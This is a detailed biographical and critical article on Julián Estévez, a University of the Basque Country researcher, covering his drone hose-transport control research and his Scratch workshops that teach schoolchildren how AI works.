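# Julián Estévez: robotics researcher and lecturer at the University of the Basque Country

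## Education, posts and research group

Julián Estévez Sanz is an engineer and computer scientist who teaches at the University of the Basque Country (UPV/EHU), a public university in northern Spain. He works in San Sebastián (Donostia) and belongs to its Computational Intelligence Group. Most of his research concerns drones that carry loads together. He has also designed workshops that teach schoolchildren how AI works, and he writes about AI for general readers.

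### Degrees and posts

Estévez studied engineering at the University of Navarra, a private university based in Pamplona, but his public biographies differ on the field. His contributor page on the science site Mapping Ignorance lists a master's degree in industrial engineering, dated 2009. His profile on the robotics news site Robohub lists a bachelor's and a master's degree in mechanical engineering from the same university. Both probably describe one course of study. The Spanish degree of *ingeniería industrial* covers machines, electricity, materials and production, and many students specialise in mechanics. In English, "industrial engineering" usually means the organisation of production, so a Spanish graduate writing for foreign readers has good reason to use "mechanical" instead.

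He then moved to computer science and took his doctorate at UPV/EHU in 2016 with the thesis *Quadrotor team modeling and control for DLO transportation*. A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors, and a DLO, or deformable linear object, is a long flexible body, such as a hose or cable, that changes shape as it moves. The work drew on both halves of his training, since Estévez had to model the mechanics of the hanging object and its pull on each drone, then devise a control strategy that kept the team stable, including in wind. *GIC Grupo Inteligencia Computacional*, UPV/EHU's list of doctoral theses supervised by the group's members, names Manuel Graña as his only supervisor, as does *Inteligencia Computacional* on research.science.eus, a portal for Basque research.

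Estévez belongs to the Faculty of Engineering of Gipuzkoa, the province whose capital is San Sebastián. Robohub lists him at the university's engineering faculty in San Sebastián. *Hybrid Modeling of Deformable Linear Objects for Their Cooperative Transportation by Teams of Quadrotors* (Estévez Sanz, López Guede and colleagues, 2022), of which he is first author, also gives the Gipuzkoa faculty as its first address.

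His rank is harder to establish, because sources give him different titles and most of the pages are undated. Robohub lists him as an assistant professor, and Mapping Ignorance as "a lecturer and a researcher". Both profiles mention his doctorate, so neither can be older than 2016. The university's research portal gives his post as *profesorado agregado* on its page *JULIAN ESTEVEZ SANZ*, which lists papers up to 2024. His profile on Sessionize, *Julian Estevez*, lists him as an associate professor. Sessionize is a platform where speakers advertise themselves to conference organisers, and the profile is evidently recent, since it includes large language models among his areas of expertise. His personal website gives his title as "Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Professor" beneath the abstract of *Online fuzzy modulated adaptive PD control for cooperative aerial transportation of deformable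 linear objects*.

The Spanish system explains most of these differences in title. Permanent academic staff at a public university are either civil servants, with the rank of *titular* or, above it, *catedrático* (full professor), or employees on permanent contracts. In the Basque Country, *agregado* is one of the contract ranks, and it requires a doctorate and a favourable assessment from an outside quality agency. It is usually translated as "associate professor", so the university's title and the one on Sessionize almost certainly describe the same job. "Assistant professor" normally translates an earlier, fixed-term post. If the Robohub profile is the older one, as seems likely, Estévez received an ordinary promotion between 2016 and 2024. His website uses "professor" in the loose English sense, and he is not a *catedrático*.

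### The Computational Intelligence Group

Computational intelligence is a family of methods that find workable solutions by learning or by trial. Engineers use them when nobody can write down the equations needed for an exact answer, or when solving those equations would take too long. The main branches are neural networks, fuzzy logic, and search methods that imitate evolution or the movement of swarms. Theses from the Computational Intelligence Group (Grupo de Inteligencia Computacional, or GIC) cover several of these branches.

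A neural network is a program that computes outputs from inputs using adjustable numbers called weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next units. Training uses examples with known answers. The program computes an output, compares it with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can give useful answers for inputs that were not among the examples. The oldest thesis on the university's list, from 1995, is about the Boltzmann machine, a special type of neural network that learns a probability distribution.

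Fuzzy logic replaces the choice between true and false with degrees of truth. For example, a drone's position error can be "large" to degree 0.7, and a controller can then apply the rule for large errors at 70 per cent strength. Swarm methods move many candidate solutions through the space of possibilities, each guided partly by the best solution found so far. A 2012 thesis used a "gravitational swarm" for graph colouring, a classic puzzle in which no two connected points may share a colour.

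Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The learner observes its situation, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many trials it comes to favour the actions that have led to higher total reward, including reward that arrives several steps later. This suits tasks where the designer can recognise success but cannot spell out how to reach it, such as making a robot drag a hose to a given spot. José Manuel López-Guede, who became one of Estévez's regular co-authors, wrote a 2012 thesis in the group on reinforcement learning for "linked multicomponent robotic systems", meaning several physically connected robots.

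Estévez's own thesis continued that line of work by extending the shared-hose problem to flying robots. In the same group, a 2009 thesis dealt with visual control of legged and linked robots, and a 2012 thesis by Borja Fernández Gauna applied reinforcement learning to linked robots, treating them as a team of learners. Graña supervised or co-supervised all of these theses.

The rest of the group's work ranges much more widely. The 56 theses on UPV/EHU's list, which ends in 2021, cover brain imaging, satellite images, speech recognition in Basque, wind turbines, hospital readmissions, trust in social networks and the behaviour of mice and rats. They share a set of methods, which students have applied to whatever field had data. This practice also explains much of the apparent scatter in Estévez's own publications.

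The Computational Intelligence Group is administratively part of the Department of Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence, according to the UPV/EHU directory *Grupos de investigación*. The group states on its home page that the Basque Government has rated it a Level A university group.

Manuel Graña Romay is the group's central figure and supervised or co-supervised 37 of those 56 theses. He is a *catedrático*, according to UPV/EHU's *Ingeniería de Sistemas y Automática*, and csauthors.net lists at least 459 papers by him between 1991 and 2024 (*Manuel Graña*). In June 2010, during a meeting of more than 130 scientists in San Sebastián on hybrid AI systems, he argued in an interview with the newspaper Noticias de Gipuzkoa that automation had already arrived and was making workers in rich countries steadily more dispensable (Tapia, 2010, *Los sistemas tecnológicos son tan inteligentes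 que la gente del primer mundo*). He blamed automatic trading programs for much of the economic crisis of the time, because they all followed the same signals and copied one another. He saw free access to basic goods as the only stable remedy. He also wanted schools to put rigour and good judgement before technology, which he thought young people absorb quickly anyway.

### Co-authors and minor research topics

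Estévez publishes mostly with the same few people. The computer science bibliography dblp's page *Julián Estévez* listed 27 items in August 2024, the earliest from 2015 and two of them preprints. Graña is an author of 24 of them and López-Guede of 20. Gorka Garate, the third regular co-author, appears on six, five of which deal with teaching AI. All four men wrote the 2022 paper on hoses and cables together, giving addresses at the engineering faculties in San Sebastián and Vitoria and the computer science faculty in San Sebastián. UPV/EHU's wider count, which includes engineering and education journals, lists 33 publications by Estévez with members of the group.

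*Julián Estévez Sanz* on research.science.eus gives the largest count of his publications, 39 up to 2024, but the number of separate works is slightly lower because the portal enters some conference papers twice, under both the proceedings volume and the book series. Outside drones and teaching, his subjects vary. Two papers model one commercial proton exchange membrane fuel cell, which makes electricity from hydrogen and oxygen. Two more model the electrical behaviour of solar panels, one of them with "extreme learning machines", neural networks that train very fast because the inner weights keep their random starting values and a single calculation sets the output weights. López-Guede, Estévez and colleagues used the same kind of network to estimate the risk of hospital readmission and to find lane markings in road images. Estévez also worked on COVID-19 with researchers from the Basque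 Mondragon University. The university's *EPS Electrónica e Informática* lists papers on a real set of patient data from the province of Álava, including one on predicting triage (the sorting of patients by urgency), and a review of machine learning tools that helped clinicians between 2020 and 2022. According to a summary under *Quadrotors* on Estévez's website, a 2024 paper presents a virtual sensor, a model that estimates the nitrogen oxide emissions of a two-megawatt gas engine. Research.science.eus also lists a 2022 paper on the real-time simulation of resin moulding, which he worked on with the Basque research centre Tecnalia. In 2020 he, J. Dominguez and Graña released a preprint on the relationship between party leaders' visibility during Spanish general election campaigns and the results.

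Computer scientists and engineers usually list first the person who did most of the work, so the order of names on these papers helps to separate Estévez's main work from his contributions to other people's. He is first author of 14 of the 27 items on dblp: eight about quadrotors, five about teaching AI, and the election study. López-Guede is first author of the papers about fuel cells, solar panels, road markings and hospital readmission. Goizalde Badiola-Zabala is first author of both conference papers on the Álava patients. Garate is first author of a 2022 paper on software for the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady waves such as a sound of constant pitch. Among the papers on minor topics, Estévez appears to have led only the election preprint. He was a collaborator on the others, in a group whose members regularly use one another's methods.

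### Work outside the university

Estévez writes on Sessionize that he also does technical due diligence for venture capital firms and other investors, checking before they invest whether a company's technology can do what its founders promise. He says he assesses the feasibility of AI and robotics projects and evaluates drones and other autonomous machines against the conditions they would meet in use, including regulation, operations, military requirements and the difficulty of working at scale. He adds that he has advised AI and robotics start-ups and helped several companies to digitalise and automate. He names no clients, which is normal for confidential work, so outsiders cannot judge how much of it he has done.

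According to the same profile, he has more than 20 years of experience in research and applied projects. He would have had to start by 2006, three years before his master's degree, and his first paper on dblp is from 2015, so the figure presumably includes work in industry or as a student.

He also describes himself as an expert for the European Commission on AI ethics and digital education, and says he has contributed to initiatives on safety and security in digital learning environments. Estévez does not specify his role, and the Commission's outside experts range from people who score grant applications for a few weeks to members of groups that draft guidance over years. The appointment rests on his own statement on Sessionize, which disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of what speakers write about themselves. His papers on teaching AI in schools, the first from 2018, do make digital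 education a natural subject for him to advise on.

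## Drones that carry hoses and cables together

Estévez's research on drones began with the problem of how several quadrotors can carry a hose or cable that hangs between them. He and his co-authors suggest uses such as bringing water to a fire and emergency power to earthquake-damaged buildings. A small drone cannot lift a long hose alone, so each drone in a team holds it at one point. The hose sags when two drones drift closer, pulls them inward when they move apart and passes jolts from one drone to the next.

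### How a hanging hose loads each drone

A uniform hose that bends freely but does not stretch takes the shape of a catenary when it hangs from two points:

y = a cosh(x/a)

Here x is the horizontal distance from the lowest point, y is the height, and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which has a U-shaped graph. The constant a equals the horizontal tension in the hose divided by its weight per unit of length, so a is larger for a tight, shallow span than for a slack, deep one. If the sag is small, x/a stays small along the whole span, and cosh(x/a) is almost equal to 1 + x²/(2a²). The curve is then very nearly the parabola y = a + x²/(2a), which a computer can evaluate faster.

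The spacing of the drones determines a. For two drones at equal height, a distance d apart, a span of length L satisfies L = 2a sinh(d/2a), where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. No simple formula gives a, so a program has to search for it. With a 120 cm span, moving the drones from 70 cm to 115 cm apart increases both a and the horizontal pull on each drone about sixfold. At 120 cm the hose would have to be perfectly straight, which would take infinite tension, and beyond that distance the equation has no solution. As the drones meet, a shrinks towards zero and x/a grows without limit. A controller that relies on the catenary can therefore fail at either end of the range.

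Each drone's vertical load is the weight of the hose between itself and the lowest point of each adjoining span, because the hose is horizontal at that point and its tension has no vertical part. If three drones fly at equal height with two equal spans between them, each of weight W, the lowest point of each span is halfway along it. Each end drone carries half a span, or W/2, while the middle drone carries half of both spans, or W. The middle drone therefore drains its battery first, a danger that Estévez pointed out in Robohub's *Cooperative payload transportation with UAVs* (2017).

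His remedy, which he explains in Mapping Ignorance's *System of quadrotors for the transportation of deformable linear objects*, is to lower the middle drone. This moves the lowest point of each span towards the middle drone, so the end drones carry more of the hose. The hose weighs 2W, so each of the three drones should carry 2W/3. An end drone carries that much when the lowest point of its span is two thirds of the way from it to the middle drone. The middle drone then carries the remaining third of both spans, also 2W/3. With 120 cm spans and drones 70 cm apart, the middle drone has to fly about 38 cm below the others. At 100 cm apart, it has to fly only about 30 cm below them, so the drones have to adjust their heights when their spacing changes.

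### From a balanced hose to adaptive control

Estévez, López-Guede and Graña introduced this scheme in *Quasi-stationary state transportation of a hose with quadrotors* (2015). "Quasi-stationary" means that the drones are already at cruising height, with the hose hanging freely at full length, and move smoothly enough for it to keep the shape of a hose at rest. According to Mapping Ignorance, a team of n drones carries n − 1 spans, and transport consists of turning one set of catenaries into the next. The assumption makes the problem manageable but leaves out take-off, landing and waves along the hose.

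The drones in these papers steer with proportional-derivative (PD) controllers. A PD controller computes a correction u from an error e, such as the distance between a drone and its planned position:

u = K_P · e + K_D · de/dt

The proportional term pushes harder the further the drone is from its target. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the motion so that the drone does not overshoot the target. The two multipliers, K_P and K_D, are the controller's gains. Each drone runs two such loops, one inside the other. The outer loop compares the drone's position with the planned path and sets a tilt angle, since a quadrotor moves sideways by tilting. The inner loop adjusts the rotors to reach that angle.

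Good gains are hard to choose because the hose changes how each drone responds. In 2016 the same three authors used particle swarm optimisation to search for a set of gains that minimised overshoot, the amount by which a drone passes its target height as the team settles into its balanced arrangement. *Hybrid Modeling of Deformable Linear Objects*, the group's 2022 paper, reports that the method succeeded and also worked for larger teams. But the gains were chosen before the flight and then stayed fixed, so they did not work for tight curves, sharp turns, or hoses of a different length or weight.

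In 2017 Estévez, Graña and López-Guede let the gains change in flight. They took the balanced heights as given and dealt with horizontal motion, in which the other drones follow a leader at a set distance. Each drone expresses its position error as a percentage of the planned value, and fuzzy rules decide which gain to adjust. Errors of about 1 to 5 per cent change K_D, and larger ones, up to 9 per cent, change K_P, with some overlap. The update for either gain has the form

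K(t + 1) = K(t) + α · e(t) · μ

where e(t) is the current error in the drone's tilt angle, μ is the degree to which the position error counts as small or large, and α is a fixed rate between 0 and 1. This is a form of gradient descent, which changes a number in small steps in whichever direction reduces the error. In simulation the method gave smooth flight under strong wind and continued to work as the authors added drones. Each drone adapts its own gains independently, which helps to explain why a larger team was no great obstacle.

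### Swinging loads and sharp turns

Estévez and López-Guede turned to take-off in 2019, modelling a single drone that lifts a weight on a taut cable. Their model ignores friction between the weight and the ground. Estévez, Garate and colleagues write in *Review of Aerial Transportation of Suspended-Cable Payloads with Quadrotors* (2024) that experiments validated the model. These may have been computer simulations rather than real flights, since Estévez's papers also call simulations "experiments".

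*A Hybrid Control Approach for the Swing Free Transportation* (Estévez, López-Guede and colleagues, 2021) moves on to a harder version of the pendulum, with a second weight hung beneath the first. This double pendulum represents a load on a hook. It is also a crude model of a hanging cable, and it makes take-off and landing easier to calculate than a catenary does.

The team replaced PD control with model predictive control in the outer loop. The controller predicts the next second of flight in ten steps and finds the commands that minimise a combined measure of distance from the planned path, swing and control effort. It applies only the first of these commands, then repeats the calculation. A Kalman filter estimates the state of the system by combining the model's predictions with noisy measurements. To keep the calculation fast, the team confined all motion to a vertical plane and used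 equations that are accurate only near hovering.

They tested it in a 32-second simulation, in which a 1 kg drone carried two 0.3 kg weights on half-metre links along a curved path. The lower weight swung by at most 0.23 radians (13 degrees), against 0.61 radians (35 degrees) when PD controllers ran both loops. They call this a threefold reduction, although the ratio is nearer 2.7. The comparison was also uneven, because the outer PD controller followed the path but was not designed to damp the swing. Other groups had already damped double pendulums with simpler controllers, and Estévez's team left a comparison with those for later. The result therefore shows that controlling the swing helps, but not that predictive control is the best way to do it.

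In 2022 the team returned to the hose and to the drone spacings at which the catenary fails. The program in *Hybrid Modeling of Deformable Linear Objects* models each span as a catenary in normal flight and switches to a parabola when the drones are closer together than a third of the span's length (d < L/3). The team chose this threshold by rule of thumb. At that distance the hose hangs in a U about 1.3 times as deep as it is wide, and the two curves are almost identical only when the sag is much smaller. The parabola is therefore less accurate there, but the program can still compute it.

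Three simulations tested the model together with the fuzzy controller from 2017. In each, three drones began 70 cm apart and carried a hose weighing 5 grams per centimetre:

- In the first simulation the leader followed a path with sharp corners, with and without wind.
- In the second, a sudden push moved the leader 80 cm sideways from a straight path.
- In the third, the team climbed in a spiral with a radius of one metre.

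The drones kept their formation in all three. When the authors removed the new features, the drones swung wide at the corners and took longer to recover from the push. However, they removed the switching model and the fuzzy adaptation together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the switch, the paper's main contribution. They also made no further height corrections when the spacing changed from its starting value, so the load was no longer exactly balanced.

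Some details in the paper are inconsistent. The stated rule covers only drones that are too close, yet the authors report that the first switch happened when two drones were too far apart. They also place the switches at 90 and 170 seconds in a 60-second run. Those figures may be counts of the simulation's 0.1-second steps, which would put the switches at 9 and 17 seconds. The authors give the length of the "catenaries" as 240 cm, but this is probably the combined length of both spans, because the drones would have started below the threshold if each span were 240 cm long. The team published its code, so other researchers can check these points.

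### Reinforcement learning and collision avoidance

The group did work with a real hose on the ground. Two papers listed on dblp, from 2015 and 2018, cover physical proofs of concept in which reinforcement learning controlled a single robot as it transported a hose. López-Guede was first author of both papers, which continued his thesis research. A proof of concept shows that a method can work on a real machine, but not how reliably. Transporting a hose is also easier on the ground than in the air, because the floor bears most of the weight and a robot in difficulty can stop.

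In *Reinforcement Learning Based Trajectory Planning for Multi-UAV Load Transportation* (2024), Estévez and his co-authors use reinforcement learning to plan a path for three quadrotors carrying a load on cables, so that the load travels smoothly without swinging. The method estimates a value function, which gives the total future reward to expect from each situation. It describes a situation by a list of features and weights them with parameters, which training adjusts in batches. At each step, the "greedy" planner takes the action with the highest estimated value. An ordinary controller then makes the drones follow the resulting path. Estévez and his co-authors report that in simulation the trained parameters fitted the value function well, a modest result because a good fit is only a means to keeping the load steady.

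His other recent subject is collision avoidance. A 2024 paper describes a low-cost vision system in which drones use cameras to estimate one another's relative positions indoors and avoid collisions, according to *Quadrotors* on his website. The avoidance is "reciprocal", so each drone relies on the others to give way too. In methods of this kind, a drone calculates which of its own velocities would lead to a collision with each neighbour, then picks a safe velocity close to its intended one. If both drones made the full correction, they could swerve back and forth, so each makes only part of it. A hybrid version of the method also makes two drones less likely to try to pass each other on different sides.

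These methods assume that each drone can move freely, which is untrue of drones that share a hose. *Enhanced Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for Linked Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which Estévez wrote with four co-authors, extends the hybrid method to pairs and triads of agents that must stay within set distances of one another. The algorithm ranks its constraints so that a group holds together while it steers around others. The team simulated many groups in cluttered spaces, where the moving obstacles were the other groups. The new method kept the groups together and did better than both older methods when agents had to move in coordination. The authors describe these tests as coming "prior to actual physical implementation". If the method works on hardware, it would give linked teams a way to avoid other traffic, which the hose papers lack.

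Estévez is also third author of *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Drone Control* (2024), a review led by Daniel Caballero-Martin. It covers the use of AI to make drones more autonomous, from simple automation to complex real-time decisions.

### Simulation and the rest of the field

The hose flights in these papers were simulated, and in 2022 the authors still listed physical experiments, with cameras to track the drones and the hose, as future work. Simulation is a sensible way to develop a controller because mistakes do no damage, but the simulated hose follows the same equations as the model being tested. In the 2022 paper, the hose itself becomes a parabola whenever the program switches. Such a test can show that the controller remains stable if the model is right, but not where a real hose would behave differently.

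The catenary model assumes no stiffness, stretch or twist, but a real fire hose is stiff and becomes stiffer under pressure. It would also contain moving water. The rotors blow air down onto the hose, and a sharp turn can send a wave along it. Real drones also have to measure their positions, which introduces errors and delays. In his 2017 article for Robohub, Estévez wrote that a fully working system would need hundreds of real tests with wind and varying loads.

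The 2024 review by Estévez and colleagues compares this work with other research from a sixteen-year period, although Estévez is partly assessing himself. Most researchers study a different problem, in which the cable only holds a compact load. They usually model the cable as a taut, weightless rod, which is simple and works well in gentle flight. Catenary models remain uncommon in aerial transport. The review names two other groups that tested them in real experiments, each with only two drones. Estévez's team used more drones and did more to share the load equally between them, but the other groups did more to show that the model works on real machines.

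According to the review, outdoor tests are very scarce across the field, partly because it is hard to measure a drone's position and speed outdoors. Wind has been studied almost entirely in simulations, and few researchers have studied landing with a load. But indoor flights are increasingly common, so the lack of even an indoor test of the three-drone hose is a weakness.

Other researchers continue to work on flexible cables. *Manipulation of Elasto-Flexible Cables with Single or Multiple UAVs* models the cable as a chain of small masses and springs instead of a smooth curve, so that it can stretch, and includes a hardware experiment with two drones. *Combined Aerial Cooperative Tethered Carrying and Path Planning for Quadrotors* (2025), a paper from outside Estévez's group on drones that carry loads through confined spaces, cites his switching model alongside other work on catenaries and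 flexible hoses.

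## Teaching schoolchildren how AI works

Estévez's outreach, like his research, began with drones. In 2016 he published a conference paper, as sole author, about a quadrotor workshop for Science Week, a programme of public events at which scientists show their work. He had moved on to AI by 2018, when he, Elizetxea and Garate described a workshop for schoolchildren in *Development of a Workshop About Artificial Intelligence for Schools*. In 2019 he and his colleagues published a set of exercises in Scratch, a programming environment in which beginners build programs by joining graphical blocks. They expanded the workshop in 2020.

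The Basque research portal's list of his work, *Publicacions de Julián Estévez Sanz*, also includes a 2021 paper on teaching university students about sustainable development in building and a 2023 paper, with López-Guede as first author, on an educational innovation project in informatics. Neither title mentions schools or AI, so the workshop papers of 2018 to 2020 are the core of his work on AI education.

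### The aim of "demystifying" AI

Estévez, Garate and colleagues (2019) describe the workshop most fully in *Using Scratch to Teach Undergraduate Students' Skills on Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objective is to "demystify" AI. They contrast the "myth of destructive AI" in films such as *Terminator* and *I, Robot* with the algorithms in everyday use, which they call "a series of simple rules applied to large series of numbers". They want pupils to become aware of those rules rather than memorise anything.

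They expect AI to transform society, the economy and jobs, and they write that society and politicians need to regulate what AI systems do and where their limits lie. They also want citizens to be able to join the debate about how people should and should not use AI.

Even so, the contrast with the films does not separate how a system works from what it can do. A chess program also applies simple rules to numbers, yet it beats every human player. Pupils who learn that the arithmetic is easy still do not know whether the system is weak, powerful or safe.

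Other teachers had used robots to introduce AI. Although Estévez is a drone researcher, he and his co-authors chose Scratch because they saw a risk that pupils would pay attention to the robot and miss the AI. Scratch also let them cover more than one algorithm.

The exercises are for pupils aged 16 to 18, although the title contains the word "undergraduate". The work probably lost some readers because of its title. Marques, Gresse von Wangenheim and Hauck (2020) excluded a 2019 paper by Estévez and colleagues from *Teaching Machine Learning in School*, their survey of teaching from elementary to high school, because they judged that it belonged to another educational stage.

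### The session and the K-means exercise

The session takes about an hour and a half. Teachers talk for 15 to 20 minutes about AI and the purpose of the workshop, then spend another 10 minutes on the algorithms. Pupils work in pairs for the next hour, spending 20 minutes on K-means clustering and 40 on neural networks. They receive nearly complete programs and fill in a few marked gaps. At the end, the teachers hand out finished versions so pupils can compare their work.

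K-means sorts points into K groups without any examples of correct answers. The standard method has four steps:

1. Choose K starting positions, called centres.
2. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position, or mean, of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

In an example with four points on a line, at 1, 2, 9 and 10, the two centres start at 1 and 2. In the first round, the point at 1 goes to the first centre and the other three go to the second. The second centre then moves to their mean, which is 7. The point at 2 is now closer to the first centre, so it changes group. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, no more points change group, and the program has found the two obvious groups.

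The workshop version stops after step 2. The program scatters the centres and the points at random across the Scratch screen. Pupils write the code that creates the points and the formula for the distance between a point and a centre:

A = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

For each point, the program finds the nearest centre and colours the point to match. The centres never move, so the exercise leaves out the means that give the method its name. In the example above, it would leave the point at 2 in a group with 9 and 10. The points are also random, so there are no real groups to find. Pupils learn the useful idea that a computer can treat "similar" as "close together", but they don't see it learn anything. They could easily believe that the program discovered the coloured groups, when the random positions of the centres determined them.

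### One neuron learns AND and OR

The first neural network exercise is better, because here the program does learn. It has a single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the pupils train it to behave like a logic gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. An OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is. The neuron first computes the weighted sum of its inputs:

N = I₁ · W₁ + I₂ · W₂

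Its output Y is 1 if N is at least 1, and otherwise 0. If Y differs from the desired output D, the program corrects each weight:

W(new) = W + I · LR · (D − Y)

LR is the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Because the formula contains the input I, a weight changes only when its input was 1 and could have contributed to the mistake.

Suppose both weights start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the program goes through the inputs in the order 00, 01, 10, 11. For AND, the neuron correctly outputs 0 for the first three pairs. It also outputs 0 for 11, which is wrong, so both weights rise to 0.5. On the next pass, 01 and 10 give a sum of 0.5, which is below the threshold, and 11 gives a sum of 1, which reaches it, so the neuron has learned AND after one update.

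OR takes four updates over two passes:

| Pass | Inputs | Sum | Output | Desired output | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | 01 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |

With both weights at 1, the neuron gets every case right on the third pass. Pupils can watch the weights change and see that the same program, with no rule for AND or OR written into it, ends up with different weights and behaves differently when given different examples. This is the central idea of machine learning, and a 16-year-old can check the arithmetic by hand.

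The pupils fill in only the update for W₂. It has the same form as the update for W₁, so a pair could complete the program by copying the pattern. The teachers supply the formulas without proof. Estévez and his co-authors avoided the usual training method because it needs derivatives, which they say pupils of this age have not yet studied.

### The second network

The other network has three inputs, two neurons in a middle or "hidden" layer, and one output neuron. The paper gives these equations:

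N₁ = X₁ · W₁ + X₂ · W₂

N₂ = X₃ · W₃

N₃ = N₁ · W₄ + N₂ · W₅

The output is 1 if N₃ is at least 0, and otherwise 0. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

N₃ = (W₁W₄) · X₁ + (W₂W₄) · X₂ + (W₃W₅) · X₃

which is a single neuron with three weights. The hidden layer only multiplies and adds, so it lets the network do nothing that one neuron could not. Extra layers become useful when the hidden neurons also apply a non-linear function, such as a threshold. The classic demonstration is "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The single neuron in the first exercise cannot learn it, because each weight would have to be at least 1 while their sum stayed below 1. A network with thresholds in its hidden layer can.

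The printed equations also contain a mistake. When all three inputs are 0, N₃ is 0 whatever the weights are, so the network outputs 1, when both AND and OR should give 0. Training cannot fix this, because every correction is multiplied by an input or a hidden value, and all of these are 0.

The Scratch program may well have been correct. The list of gaps for pupils to fill includes an update of "B₂", which does not appear in the equations and is probably a bias, a constant that a neuron adds to its sum. A suitable bias would push N₃ below 0 when all the inputs are 0, and the network could then represent both gates. The hidden layer would still be redundant, so pupils would have worked through a longer calculation without learning why networks have more than one layer.

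### Evidence that the workshop changes pupils' views

The paper describing these exercises reports no measured results. Its authors planned to run the workshop several times and assess it with education researchers.

In a second paper from the same year, *Gentle Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for High-School Students Using Scratch*, Estévez, Garate and Graña (2019) tested a workshop on the same two algorithms by giving pupils questionnaires before and after it. They describe the experiments as preliminary and the results as "encouraging". According to a summary by Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania, they analysed the answers of 37 high-school pupils from a technology branch and concluded that the pupils had gained a more realistic understanding of AI, including its possible benefits and its limits.

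In *Findings on Teaching Machine Learning in High School*, a review of 30 studies, Martins and Gresse von Wangenheim (2023) list this study among those in which pupils came to understand neural networks, including how to judge a network's performance and how training parameters affect it. They also say it provides evidence that pupils learned to see the similarity between two quite different situations once both were framed as prediction problems. They class it as a course that requires some prior mathematics.

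There was probably no control group. *Artificial intelligence (AI) learning tools in K-12 education* (Yim and Su, 2023), a review of 46 studies, lists the paper under surveys before and after teaching, and names other studies as the ones that compared a control group with a treatment group. If the session opened with the same talk as in the first paper, the teachers told pupils that AI is less mysterious than it looks and then asked them how they saw AI, so some pupils may have repeated what they had heard. A comparison group that heard the talk but skipped the exercises would show whether the programming added anything. The pupils had also chosen a technical course, so they were probably more at ease with the mathematics than most pupils their age.

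*Expansion of an Evidence-Based Workshop for Teaching of Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2021), the published version of the 2020 conference paper, makes a more confident claim than the original. According to the abstract, the workshop had already proved itself as a way to demystify AI and explain its mathematical basis. The abstract describes two simple algorithms that pupils "will be able to understand and practice with", but mentions no new trial, number of pupils or control group. One before-and-after study of 37 pupils supports a weaker conclusion, that the workshop is practicable and may have changed some opinions.

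Weak evidence is common in this field. Martins and Gresse von Wangenheim found that most evaluations were case studies, and both reviews call for more rigorous research. Problems persist in newer work such as *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (2026), in which pupils answered anonymously on paper, so the researchers could compare the groups before and after the workshops but not follow individuals. Stronger designs are possible in ordinary schools, though. In *When AI Is—and Is Not—Needed*, Erbaş and Topçubaşı (2026) tested 93 third-graders from four classes before and after an eight-week course with LEGO. About half took the course, while the rest continued their normal lessons.

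### One neuron and the AI of 2026

Schoolchildren now encounter AI mainly through assistants such as Gemini and Claude, which run on large language models. These networks have billions of weights, and developers train them largely by having them predict the next piece of a text and correcting the weights after each error. The single neuron learns in much the same way on a far smaller scale, so pupils who have watched its two weights settle will find it easier to understand that nobody wrote an assistant's answers in advance.

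A single artificial neuron that computes AND is a poor guide to what large AI systems can do. In *Learning Factors in AI-Augmented Education* (2025), high-school pupils used Gemini and Claude to build applications in the programming language Python, largely by describing what they wanted. The neuron is also a poor guide to how opaque such systems are. Nobody can work out a language model's behaviour from its weights the way anyone can see why a neuron with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 computes AND. Estévez wrote about this difficulty in 2017.

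The phrase "simple rules" can mislead here too. Programmers write only the rule that adjusts the weights, not the resulting behaviour. Erbaş and Topçubaşı treat the ability to tell machine learning from rule-based automation as a goal in itself, and pupils who remember only that AI is "simple rules" may well confuse the two.

Other courses start from what pupils can build or what they will encounter. *A Differentiated Discussion About AI Education K-12* (2021) argues that university courses can concentrate on algorithms, but that in schools it matters more for pupils to build models and gain a general understanding. Many schools use Google's Teachable Machine, with which pupils train an image classifier on their own webcam pictures without writing code. The Australian workshops covered how AI learns from data, as well as ethics, privacy, deepfakes, misinformation and careers. These courses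 are closer than Estévez's exercises to pupils' daily experience and to the public debate he wants pupils to join. But they can leave out how the algorithms work, which his workshop has the advantage of showing. His workshop would work best as one lesson in a longer course.

The largest gap in the neural network exercises is that pupils train the neuron on every possible input. People use machine learning because a trained system can handle new cases, and they worry about it partly because it can get them wrong. Teachers could show both with the existing program by leaving the input 11 out of the training examples. A neuron trained on the other three cases of OR still reaches weights of 1 and 1 and gives the right output for 11. A neuron trained on the other three cases of AND makes no mistakes during training, so its weights stay at 0 and it gets 11 wrong.

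## Writing about AI for the public

In August 2017, Estévez published an article for adults on the difficulty of understanding neural networks, about a year before his first paper on teaching them to schoolchildren. It is one of four articles he wrote in English for Mapping Ignorance, a site run by UPV/EHU's Chair of Scientific Culture. These are his earliest known popular articles. The oldest, judging by the apparent order of the archive, is about robot navigation on Mars. He begins it by forecasting that robots will enter daily life in transport, care and factories, and notes that outdoor machines can steer by GPS. The other two cover drones that carry hoses and the links between AI and neuroscience.

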